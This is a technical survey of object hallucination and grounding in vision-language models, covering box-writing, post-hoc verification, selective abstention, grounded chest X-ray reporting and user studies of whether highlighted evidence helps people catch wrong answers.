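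The training taught the models to locate objects in images. Adding grounded captions to the region examples raised the share of RefCOCO phrases for which Vicuna located the correct object from 61.9% to 73.7%, but hallucination did not fall correspondingly.

The effect on POPE was inconsistent. For the Objects365 classes that COCO lacks, training on both kinds of data together raised accuracy on adversarial questions in all four rows and lowered it on random ones. Llama-3 gained 3 points on adversarial questions and lost 11 on random ones. Training that made the models answer "no" more often would produce this pattern, because it would help on questions about plausible but absent objects and hurt on questions about objects that are present.

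These models were small, processed images at 224 by 224 pixels, and had much less training than Shikra. Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that an effect might appear at a larger scale.

In *PostAlign*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly reproduce and partly dispute the result. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Training the 7-billion-parameter version to write the box for a given phrase barely changed its average POPE accuracy, which was 80.7% compared with 80.5%. Adding captions that contained boxes raised it to 82.5%.

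Their own design reached 84.4%. Before answering, the model writes a location marker like GLaMM's, which yields a box as well as a mask. If the object is absent, the model learns to write a rejection marker instead. On questions with a false premise, such as the breed of a dog that isn't in the picture, human raters accepted 2.0% of answers without markers, 9.9% with location markers and 33.2% once the rejection marker was available.

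Most of that gain therefore came from training on absent objects, not from training to locate present ones. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) likewise reports a 2.0-point gain on POPE for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from adding harder negative examples to its preference training. Neither result covers free captions, and Geigle and colleagues' finding on those still seems to lack a direct test on current models. For now, a builder who wants fewer false objects has more reason to add training examples with absent objects than to add bounding boxes.

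### Writing boxes alongside the text

Geigle and colleagues also asked the models trained on grounded captions to give a box for every object they mentioned. On Objects365, this lowered $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ by an average of 1.1 points compared with ordinary captions from the same models. On COCO, five of the eight models hallucinated slightly more.

The captions also omitted more objects. For Vicuna with both kinds of grounding data, the published averages imply that false mentions on Objects365 fell from about 23 to 18 per 100 captions, while true mentions fell from about 156 to 134. False mentions fell by a larger proportion, but the captions lost about four true mentions for each false one removed.

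Having to draw boxes did little to stop the model from describing objects that weren't there. In one example, it described a woman who wasn't in the painting and drew a box for her. In another, it wrote "two elephants" and put the second box around a rhinoceros. A reader who looks at the second box can see the mistake, so boxes may still be useful for checking what the model writes.

Other methods reduce false objects more without using boxes. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning* added a carefully worded instruction before InstructBLIP's captioning prompt, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ fell from 25.8% to 20.9%. Shorter captions are a common side effect of these methods too. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) gives an example in which its method removed an invented oven from the caption of a kitchen photograph and kept the refrigerator and sink, but the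 caption became shorter and less fluent.

Giving a model boxes from a separate detector doesn't necessarily help either. When *GroundSight* (2025) gave a model boxes from Grounding DINO, accuracy on visual questions dropped by nearly 5% and the hallucination rate stayed about the same. Writing or receiving boxes thus does little to reduce hallucination, and the small gains in captions come with a loss of true detail.

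### Checking each object afterwards

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, leave the first answer alone until it is finished and then have the same model check it. The procedure needs no training:

1. The vision-language model answers the question or writes a caption.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists the objects in the answer.
3. The vision-language model gives a box for each object.
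4. A program draws the box on the image in red, and the vision-language model describes that region seven times.
5. GPT-3.5 checks whether each description contains the object.
6. GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer without the objects that failed.

An object's score is the share of its descriptions that mention it, and the object fails if the score is below 0.1. With seven descriptions, one mention is enough to pass. Xie and colleagues found that stricter thresholds rejected many real objects. Raising the threshold to 0.3, which requires three mentions, reduced LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy from 91.6% to 87.0%, the same accuracy as with no checking.

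The table shows results before and after checking, in per cent. Caption F1 covers the objects mentioned.

| Model | POPE accuracy | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ | $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ | Caption F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.6 → 87.0 | 32.1 → 21.7 | 88 → 64 | 60.1 → 64.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.4 → 85.9 | 13.0 → 9.2 | 46 → 34 | 66.0 → 67.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.0 → 91.6 | 16.2 → 8.7 | 52 → 30 | 73.2 → 77.5 |
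| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.2 → 88.0 | 8.3 → 6.9 | 42 → 30 | 73.0 → 74.4 |

Because the rewriting step can only remove objects, the rise in F1 shows that the gain from removing false objects outweighed the loss of true ones. The gains are smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four models, and the samples are small. POPE accuracy comes from 900 questions, so Qwen2.5-VL's gain amounts to 16 answers. Every $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ value is an even whole number, as it would be with 50 captions. If that was the sample size, Qwen2.5-VL's $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ improvement comes from six captions.

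The check takes a lot of computation. An answer with $N$ objects requires $15N + 3$ model calls if each step runs separately. A caption with five objects therefore needs 78 calls, 41 to the vision-language model and 37 to GPT-3.5. On POPE, where there is usually one object to check, R-CoV needed about 13 seconds per question to outperform the unchecked model.

R-CoV can work even though the model always returns a box, including for objects that don't exist. When asked to locate a nonexistent handbag, LLaVA-1.5 boxed a hand, and for a nonexistent backpack it boxed a skier. When it then described those regions, it mentioned neither object. The region also has to be shown in context. When the model was given a crop instead of the full image with the region outlined, POPE accuracy fell to 83.9%, below the score without checking.

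The same model makes and checks the claim, so the check fails if the model repeats its mistake. Using seven descriptions gives little protection against this, since they all come from the same model and the same box. DeepEyes reported finding the target in nearly all the wrong crops it received, even though the target was absent, so it would probably confirm its own hallucinations, whereas FaithTwI might not.

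A separate detector would avoid that dependence but would make errors of its own. *EVA* (Lei, Chen and Liu, 2026) lets a model call tools for reading text, parsing charts and locating objects. The model can change its choice of tool after seeing the results, and a final step checks whether the evidence supports the answer. On HallusionBench, a set of questions with misleading images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 46.4 to 54.4 and GPT-5.5's from 62.3 to 64.4. Qwen2.5-VL's average time per question rose from 4.4 to 9.8 seconds.

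On POPE, EVA raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 87.4% to 88.1%. But Qwen2.5-VL's precision fell from 96.8% to 94.1% while its recall rose, which means it hallucinated more with EVA than without it. If half of the 3,000 questions concern absent objects, its false yes answers roughly doubled, from about 38 to 76. Its accuracy still improved because it found more of the objects that were present.

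Lei and colleagues also examined 50 of EVA's failures. In 34, the model had chosen the wrong tool or settings, or the tool had returned wrong or insufficient evidence. In the other 16, the evidence was sound and the model misused it.

Checking captions after they are generated is the best-supported method for removing false objects from them. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) also reports lower CHAIR scores for LLaVA-1.5 and attributes them to an explicit verification stage. Marking exactly where a caption is wrong is harder. *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark for locating and explaining caption errors, reports that the task is still difficult for current models.

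### Scoring the evidence to decide when to answer

A system can also withhold a doubtful answer instead of revising it. Coverage is then the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. EVICT hides evidence to decide whether to answer, while *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) trains a second model to judge the evidence the first model supplies.

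The answering model must zoom in on the image and return its crops with its reasoning and answer. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, receives all of this and estimates three values between 0 and 1: whether the answer is correct ($c_{corr}$), whether the crops show the relevant region ($c_{loc}$), and whether the answer agrees with the crops ($c_{coh}$). The final score is

$$c_{sel} = 0.6\,c_{corr} + 0.3\,c_{loc} + 0.1\,c_{coh}$$

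Suppose the threshold is 0.7. An answer with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.61, so the system withholds it even though it looks correct. An answer with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.84 and goes to the user.

In training, a crop counts as well placed if it contains at least 75% of the reference box, or an average of at least 75% if there are several boxes. A crop of the whole image would meet this criterion, $c_{loc}$, so it doesn't reward precise evidence. The agreement labels come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which matched human judgements on 92% of 200 samples.

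Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, then applied it to o3 and Gemini-3-Pro. The table gives the percentage of questions each system could answer within an error limit. The baseline is a selector of the same size that sees the same crops but was trained only to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Benchmark | Error limit | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini-3-Pro, correctness only | Gemini-3-Pro, SIEVES |
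|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 5% | 0.0 | 23.1 | 40.7 | 95.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 1% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 5% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 20% | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 3.8 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

The 95.0% is less impressive because Gemini-3-Pro already answered 94.3% of the V\* questions correctly. Coverage remains low elsewhere. On VizWiz, a system that tolerates a 20% error rate would still withhold about 90% of its answers. The differences are also smaller when averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%. Average coverage rose from 61.0% to 70.8% for o3 on V\*, and from 58.9% to 59.8% for Gemini-3-Pro on AdVQA.

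Region quality alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. For Pixel-Reasoner's answers, a selector trained only on localization had an average coverage of 17.3% over the five benchmarks, compared with 24.1% for one trained only on correctness. Combining all three values gave 27.0%. A well-placed crop thus adds useful information to an estimate of correctness but can't replace it. The selector takes half a second and costs less than 1% of the price of the answer.

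### Looking again under a statistical guarantee

SIEVES reports coverage at an error limit but doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold for new questions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, provide such a guarantee for single claims, such as "there is a dog". Let $\ell(x)$ be the average log-probability of the claim's tokens given image $x$, and $\ell(\varnothing)$ the same with a black image. The score is

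$$s = \ell(x) - \ell(\varnothing)$$

A claim that depends on the image should score high. The system makes claims above a threshold and withholds the rest.

To set the threshold, a program counts the errors among labelled claims that score above each candidate threshold. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate, because the error rate in a small sample can be lower than the true rate by chance. With 5 errors in 100 accepted claims, for example, the 90% upper limit is about 9%. The program corrects for having tried many thresholds and chooses the lowest one whose limit is within the target. The resulting error rate stays within the target with a probability of at least 90% if new claims resemble the labelled ones.

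Holding the error rate to 10% in this way allowed LLaVA-1.5 to make only 23% of claims about whether objects were present. Xu and colleagues therefore let the system examine five crops when a claim's score is borderline, and use the highest score from any view:

$$s_{acq} = \max\big(\ell(x),\, \ell(x^{(1)}), \dots, \ell(x^{(5)})\big) - \ell(\varnothing)$$

A small dog may be clear only in a crop. But taking the maximum can also raise the score of a false claim. If the threshold is 0.5 and a false claim scores 0.3 on the full image and 0.6 on one crop, the system now makes it. Keeping the old threshold raised coverage to 60%, but the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. Setting the threshold again on the scores after cropping restores the guarantee:

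| Error target | Coverage without crops (%) | Coverage with crops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 6 |
| 10% | 23 | 32 |
| 20% | 28 | 42 |

At the 5% target, cropping does worse because the program has to search more combinations of settings and apply a larger correction.

The method also works on claims from a model's own captions. Xu and colleagues took one object mention from each of 1,563 LLaVA-1.5 captions, and 20.6% of the mentions were false. With a 10% target, the system could keep 34% of the mentions when it used crops and 24% when it didn't. With a 5% target, it couldn't keep any.

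This filtering also removes many true details. About 79 of every 100 mentions were true, so a system that keeps only 34 must drop at least 45 true ones. The guarantee covers only the average error among object mentions, so it doesn't apply to colours, counts or relations in the same caption. Crops also don't suit every kind of claim. To check "A is left of B", Xu and colleagues had to compare the image with its mirror image, because both objects are visible whether or not the claim is true.

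## Chest X-ray reports with a box for each finding

A single wrong sentence in a radiology report drafted by a model can harm a patient. As Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, a false finding can lead to scans, biopsies or treatment that the patient doesn't need, and a missed one delays diagnosis. Linking a sentence to the wrong region adds another risk. Suppose a draft reports a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on the left, but the box is on the right lung. The reader has to work out which is wrong, and may treat the healthy side if they trust the wrong one.

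Text-only scores respond weakly to location errors. Mahmood, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality Through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings*, inserted errors into 500 chest X-ray reports. Altering a finding changed RadGraph F1, which compares medical terms and their relations, by 0.3, but altering its location changed the score by only 0.15.

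Bannur and colleagues define a grounded report as a list of sentences, each describing at most one finding and carrying zero or more boxes. An invented report shows the possibilities:

| Sentence | Boxes |
|---|---|
| There is fluid around both lungs. | Two |
| The heart is enlarged. | One |
| There is a diffuse haze over both lungs. | None, because it has no specific location |
| There is no pneumothorax. | None, because there is nothing to mark |

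### MAIRA-2

Bannur and colleagues built MAIRA-2 (2024) to generate chest X-ray reports with a box for each finding. The model requires the current frontal X-ray. It can also take a lateral (side) view, the previous frontal X-ray with its report, and the sections of the current report that give the reason for the scan, the technique, and whether the radiologist compared it with earlier scans. The model converts each image into 1,369 visual tokens.

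After each sentence about a finding with a location, the model writes the corners of one or more boxes. It has 100 location tokens for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones, so each token covers about 5 pixels of the 518-pixel image. The model places all boxes on the current frontal image, even when it has other views. As in Kosmos-2, a box cannot influence its own sentence because the model writes the sentence first.

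The training data has 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, and 72,226 of them are grounded reports, mostly from a private collection of US hospital scans. The table gives MAIRA-2's RadFact scores (in per cent) on GR-Bench, which is a test set from the same collection, and on PadChest-GR, a public Spanish dataset.

| Test set | Direction | Logical | Grounding | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-Bench | Precision | 74.1 | 68.8 | 33.5 |
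| GR-Bench | Recall | 72.8 | 90.6 | 34.2 |
| PadChest-GR | Precision | 56.0 | 80.2 | 37.1 |
| PadChest-GR | Recall | 51.4 | 76.6 | 23.8 |

Dividing spatial precision by grounding precision gives the share of boxed sentences whose text agrees with the reference report. For MAIRA-2 on GR-Bench, this is 33.5 / 68.8, or about 49%, compared with 74.1% for all sentences. Statements of normal findings evidently raise the overall figure. Dividing spatial recall by grounding recall implies that MAIRA-2 reported only about 38% of the boxed findings in the GR-Bench references and 31% of those in PadChest-GR. So choosing the right findings was a bigger problem than placing the boxes.

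The boxes on GR-Bench also seem too large. They usually covered the reference boxes but often extended well beyond them. One possible cause is that 60,463 of the grounded training reports followed older guidelines, which produced fewer and larger boxes.

A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 GR-Bench reports judged them more favourably, accepting 123 of 135 sentences unchanged. Part of the difference may arise because RadFact counts a sentence as wrong if it is only partly right. Of the 25 errors the radiologist found, 15 were omissions, two of them clinically significant. The review covered only the text, so it doesn't show whether the boxes helped.

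### How PadChest-GR got its boxes

*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) started from reports written at one hospital in Spain. GPT-4 split the reports into sentences, each about a single finding, and translated them into English. Fourteen radiologists at the hospital, nine senior and five junior, then checked the studies and drew the boxes, with two working independently on each abnormal finding. The dataset covers 4,555 studies, 1,456 of them normal, and has 7,037 sentences about present findings and 3,422 about absent ones.

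The dataset has a second set of boxes for 5,242 findings, and the median IoU between the two sets is 0.530, so nearly half of these pairs would fail at the usual threshold of 0.5. About 970 other findings have only one set, perhaps because the second reader drew nothing, so the true disagreement is probably larger. Where the two readers differed, a program selected the official version. Its rules, in order of priority, favored any boxes over none, boxes that lay mostly inside the other reader's, and boxes drawn by a senior radiologist.

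Some of the disagreement comes from using rectangles. For scattered nodules or patchy lung changes, some readers drew many small boxes and others drew a single large one. A box that contains a whole long catheter also covers much of the chest around it.

The dataset also has few examples of some urgent findings. Pneumothorax appears in only ten images, too few to measure how well a model draws boxes around it.

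### Boxes written with the report or added afterwards

*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) describes MedGrounder, a small model that adds boxes to finished sentences. It takes an X-ray and one sentence, proposes five boxes with a confidence score for each, and keeps those that pass a threshold. It can therefore return no box, one or several, whereas most earlier models for this task always returned one.

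MedGrounder first trained on a large set of report sentences that software had linked to parts of the anatomy. Many of these links were useless, such as boxes on both lungs for a sentence saying they were clear, so Zhang and colleagues removed about 80% of the boxes. On PadChest-GR, a model trained on the original set never correctly returned an empty result, while one trained on the cleaned set did so for 86.5% of the sentences that needed one. Fine-tuning on boxes drawn by radiologists then produced the results below. A sentence counts as correct only if every reference box has a match and there are no extra boxes.

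| Model | No region (%) | One region (%) | Several regions (%) | All 2,112 sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransVG, which always draws one box | 0 | 54.4 | 0 | 25.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 91.0 | 45.8 | 14.9 | 60.7 |
| MedGrounder | 89.7 | 47.6 | 24.5 | 62.2 |

Most sentences without a region describe something as normal or absent, so a model could recognise many of them from the wording alone. The score in the first column therefore doesn't show whether MedGrounder would withhold a box from a finding that the report generator had invented.

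To compare the two approaches on whole reports, Zhang and colleagues had MAIRA-2 write text and boxes in one pass, then had it write only text and let MedGrounder add the boxes. They also paired MedGrounder with a smaller report generator, CXRMate-RRG24. That generator had trained on scans from the PadChest-GR test set, so they compared all three systems on the 38 cases without overlap. These are F1 scores, in per cent:

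| System | Cases | Grounding | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, one pass | 915 | 77.63 | 27.92 |
| MAIRA-2 text, MedGrounder boxes | 915 | 75.41 | 28.17 |
| MAIRA-2, one pass | 38 | 89.89 | 52.03 |
| MAIRA-2 text, MedGrounder boxes | 38 | 95.45 | 53.52 |
| CXRMate-RRG24 text, MedGrounder boxes | 38 | 97.14 | 41.58 |

The two approaches are about equal on the full set. The 38 cases don't show which is better either, and these cases are clearly unrepresentative, since MAIRA-2's spatial score is almost twice as high on them as on the full set. CXRMate-RRG24 with MedGrounder has the best grounding score on the 38 cases but the worst spatial score, because CXRMate-RRG24 wrote more false sentences, which lower only the spatial score.

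Adding boxes afterwards can save time and human annotation. CXRMate-RRG24 and MedGrounder together took 225 milliseconds per image, compared with 1,229 for MAIRA-2, and MedGrounder used about a tenth as many human-annotated phrases as MAIRA-2. A hospital could also replace the report generator without retraining the part that draws boxes.

### Findings that a box can't establish

**Diffuse findings** have no clear edge. Radiologists annotating PadChest-GR were told to draw no boxes if the boxes would cover more than half the image, and 11.7% of abnormal findings have no box. Osteopenia (low bone density), for example, has only one box across 13 images. Without a box, a diffuse finding looks the same as a normal finding or one that wasn't successfully linked to a region. A separate "whole image" label would remove that ambiguity.

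When models do box diffuse findings, the boxes are rough. On MS-CXR, a smaller set of boxed phrases, MedGrounder matched the reference boxes exactly for every enlarged heart but for only 25.0% of phrases about oedema (fluid in the lungs). Its score for oedema was 82.8% on a looser F1 measure, which counts a box as correct if its centre falls in the right region. Such a box can direct a reader to the right area but shouldn't be used as an outline of the disease.

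Comparisons with an earlier scan need evidence from both images. A reader can't check "The effusion is unchanged" from a box on the current X-ray alone, and an effusion that has resolved leaves nothing to box. PadChest-GR labels 629 sentences as describing change or stability, but 323 of them belong to studies with no linked earlier scan. A model trained on those 323 sentences learns to write comparisons without seeing the earlier scan.

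Bannur and colleagues tested how MAIRA-2 uses earlier scans by removing the previous image and report from 2,181 cases. They used a slightly earlier version of the model, without boxes. This version still mentioned a comparison in 72.9% of its reports, down from 85.6%. The input still included the section stating whether the radiologist had compared scans, which probably prompted many of these mentions. When a system states that something has changed, it should show a box on each scan. If it has no earlier scan, it should leave the statement out.

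MAIRA-2 also can't put a box on the lateral view, even when a finding may be visible only there. Some small effusions are hidden behind the diaphragm on the frontal image, and the model's F1 for effusions fell from 71.4% to 64.7% without the lateral view and the technique section.

**Statements of absence** can't be linked to a small region of the image. "No pneumothorax" depends on the edges of both lungs, and "no other significant findings", the usual negative sentence in PadChest-GR, depends on the entire image. Boxes help a reader check the findings a model reported, but an overlooked finding has no sentence and therefore no box. Omissions were the most common error in the review of MAIRA-2.

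### Removing the finding from the image

Gurram and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about a finding depend on the part of the image that shows it. They used software to replace the marked lesion with plausible tissue, then made a control image by filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere. For each image, the model answered a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The images included colonoscopy, ultrasound, MRI and CT as well as chest X-rays.

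Nine commercial models answered correctly for 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images with lesions. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported the finding in 41.1% to 61.6% of cases. Erasing a lesion can leave traces of disease, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they checked. Even on those 20, the models reported the missing finding 43.3% of the time on average. None of the models reported a finding on a blank image, so they do use the image to some extent.

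Training on erased images helped, but the trained model, MedScope-4B, still missed many real lesions. On new external data, it reported 8.3% of erased findings, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported 31.5% to 42.3%. But it recognised only 47.6% of the lesions that were present, against 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also showed no advantage on pairs of unedited colonoscopy images with and without a polyp. The experiment left out 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings, so its results don't cover this kind of finding, which is also the hardest to box.

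*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covers the marked region with a black rectangle and, as a control, covers the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This position matches the marked region better than a corner of the image would because the two lungs look alike, though the control would fail for a finding on both sides. Gurram and colleagues report that in this study a language model with no image answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that received the X-rays.

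*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model responds when the evidence is missing. Radiologists marked the relevant region in 300 medical cases, including chest X-rays, and a program greyed out either that region or everything else. The model then chose from five answers, one of which was that the image was insufficient. That answer was correct when the relevant region was hidden.

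The benchmark's grounding measure is accuracy with only the region visible minus accuracy with the region hidden. A high value isn't always good, because it can come from low accuracy with the region hidden, so the measure has to be read alongside that accuracy. A model that answers 80% correctly from the region alone and recognises 30% of the hidden regions scores 50 points, while one that manages 95% and 90% scores only 5 despite doing better on both. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest value of the 16 models, 49.5 points, while a radiologist who took the same test scored 4.5.

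MedVIGIL also includes questions with a false premise, such as one about a finding that isn't in the image. The radiologist failed to reject the premise in 5.8% of these. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall in May 2026, failed in 22.0% and GPT-5.5 in 36.8%.

Annotators chose the regions in these tests, whereas *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the model's own text. Its detector finds a candidate region for each phrase the model has written, alters that region and has the same model respond again. The region is therefore tested rather than assumed to support the phrase, but the detector can't catch findings the model omitted.

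### Clinicians reading with and without boxes

No study seems to have given clinicians the same generated reports with and without boxes and measured their reading time and the errors they caught or accepted. Bannur and colleagues cite interviews in which radiologists said that text such as "left lung consolidation" is often enough to locate a finding. The radiologists expected boxes to help more with small or overlapping findings, such as a mass behind the heart.

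Studies of AI drafts mostly test the text. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited AI drafts produced better reports than colleagues who wrote their own. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) timed two radiologists on ten cases, first without AI, then with a list of abnormalities, then with the model's full reasoning. The radiologists had already read each X-ray before they saw the AI output, so the times don't measure how much time the output saved. Readers who have good AI output also don't always use it well. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI model alone outperformed the readers it was assisting on 35 chest X-rays.

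*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) is the closest test of marks on the image. Three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the display of a computer-aided detection system, which marks suspected lesions. With the display, they looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but took an estimated 4.9 seconds longer per case. The last two columns show how often each reader followed the system when it was wrong.

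| Reader | Seconds with display | Seconds without | Accepted false alarms (%) | Accepted misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 41.7 |

All three readers accepted missed findings more often than false ones. The fastest reader accepted the most errors of both kinds, although three people are too few to establish a link with speed. A trial of grounded reports would therefore need drafts with omitted findings as well as false ones, and some true findings with the box in the wrong place. Each radiologist should see a given case only once, randomly assigned to appear with or without boxes, so that any difference comes from the boxes and not from having read the X-ray before.

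## Showing highlighted evidence to people who check answers

A study of whether boxes help people check answers has to report how often people accept right answers separately from how often they reject wrong ones. Most answers from a good model are right, so overall accuracy can rise even while people miss more errors. The study also has to report how long each judgement takes and how confident people feel.

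### Higher accuracy with more missed errors

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for highlighted text. Their prompt makes a model repeat the question with tags around the key facts and put matching tags in its answer. Software then displays the tagged text as coloured highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same answers without them.

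Highlights cut the average time by 24%, from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. Students accepted 84.5% of right answers with highlights, compared with 78.8% without. But they rejected only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72.2% without.

To estimate the effect in ordinary use, let $M$ be the share of answers the model gets right, and let $H_c$ and $H_i$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that people judge correctly. Overall accuracy is then

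$$P = M H_c + (1-M) H_i$$

Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 900 | 709 | 760 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 28 | 45 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 81.5% |

With highlights, people's accuracy rises by about three points. They accept 51 more right answers but also 17 more wrong ones (45 instead of 28), so highlights do net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. At these rates, highlights raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. On SpartQA, a set of spatial questions that the models often got wrong, people's accuracy was about two points lower with highlights, according to the *HoT* estimates.

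The size of these effects is uncertain because students had two minutes per answer, and the study counted a time-out as a judgment that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably timed out more often. That would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, which matches both reported differences.

A measure of overreliance can also be low even when people miss most of a model's errors. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of people who judge a model's answers without seeing the image, defines overreliance as the fraction of interactions in which a person believed a wrong answer. If the total includes interactions where the model was right, the fraction stays low for an accurate model even when people believe every wrong answer.

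### Marks on images and web pages

There is little direct evidence on whether boxes help people check answers. The closest test is of *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension that links answers to places on a web page. It numbers the elements of the page, and the model cites an element's number with each claim. Clicking the citation scrolls to that element and marks it with a box, arrow or circle. If the evidence is inside a map or chart, another model call annotates a screenshot.

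In the study, 92 people each did eight tasks, some with marks and some without, judging a mix of right and wrong answers. With marks, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. If half the answers were wrong, as the design suggests, the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected rose by a combined 24 points. Error detection seems unlikely to have fallen, because acceptance of right answers would then have had to rise by more than 24 points. In *HoT*, the average of the same two rates fell from 75.5% to 69.7%.

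Without help, *PageGuide* participants had to search a cluttered page, while the students in *HoT* already had a short question in front of them. Marks may therefore help more when the evidence is hard to find. However, the *PageGuide* averages combine text with images, and single answers with multi-step tasks. For wrong answers that rest on visual evidence, an even split would give only about 92 judgements with marks and 92 without. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 14 points.

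Other studies test marks on images in tasks that don't involve checking answers. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), people counted fish with and without correct boxes. The boxes significantly reduced counting errors but did not significantly change how long people took. This suggests that boxes help people find objects, but the comparison did not test whether they help people reject wrong answers.

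In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for targets while a head-mounted display gave cues about where to look. The cues were imperfect 17% of the time, which lowered the combined accuracy of person and cue by 15%. People were biased towards following the cue in every version of the display, but not entirely blindly, since they responded more slowly when it was wrong.

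Heat maps are an older way to mark the parts of an image that matter to a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's decisions, with 30 people in each condition. Some trained with maps of whatever stood out in the image, which contained no information about the classifier. They predicted its decisions less well than people who trained without maps, so poor highlighting can be worse than none, at least for this task.

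### Full sources, passages and explanations

Studies of text have to fill the gap, and they provide the clearest comparisons of different kinds of support. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

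The published averages make it possible to estimate how well each group detected errors. If $A$ is the share of all answers that people accepted, and 30% of the answers were wrong, then

$$H_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{P-A}{0.3}\right)$$

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
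| All answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Right answers accepted, estimated (%) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers rejected, estimated (%) | 74 | 81 | 41 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Both kinds of support made checking faster, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations missed more than half of the wrong answers and were as confident as everyone else, so asking users how sure they were would not have revealed the missed errors.

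This was a harsh test of explanations because the model was prompted to justify whatever answer it received, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer. An explanation that assessed the answer honestly might do less harm. People who used the passages, however, rejected more correct answers. They were especially reluctant to accept lists and summaries, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them.

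*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of showing people evidence from the effect of showing them a verdict. Participants judged whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output, except for one group that had no help. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

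People who saw the assistant's search results and quotes, but not its verdict, judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the assistant was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for people with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those with no help when it was wrong.

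When the assistant gives a wrong verdict, it may have found a good quote and misread it, leaving people with sound evidence to work from. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these cases from ones where the evidence was bad. A misplaced box would be a harder test than a sound quote with a wrong verdict.

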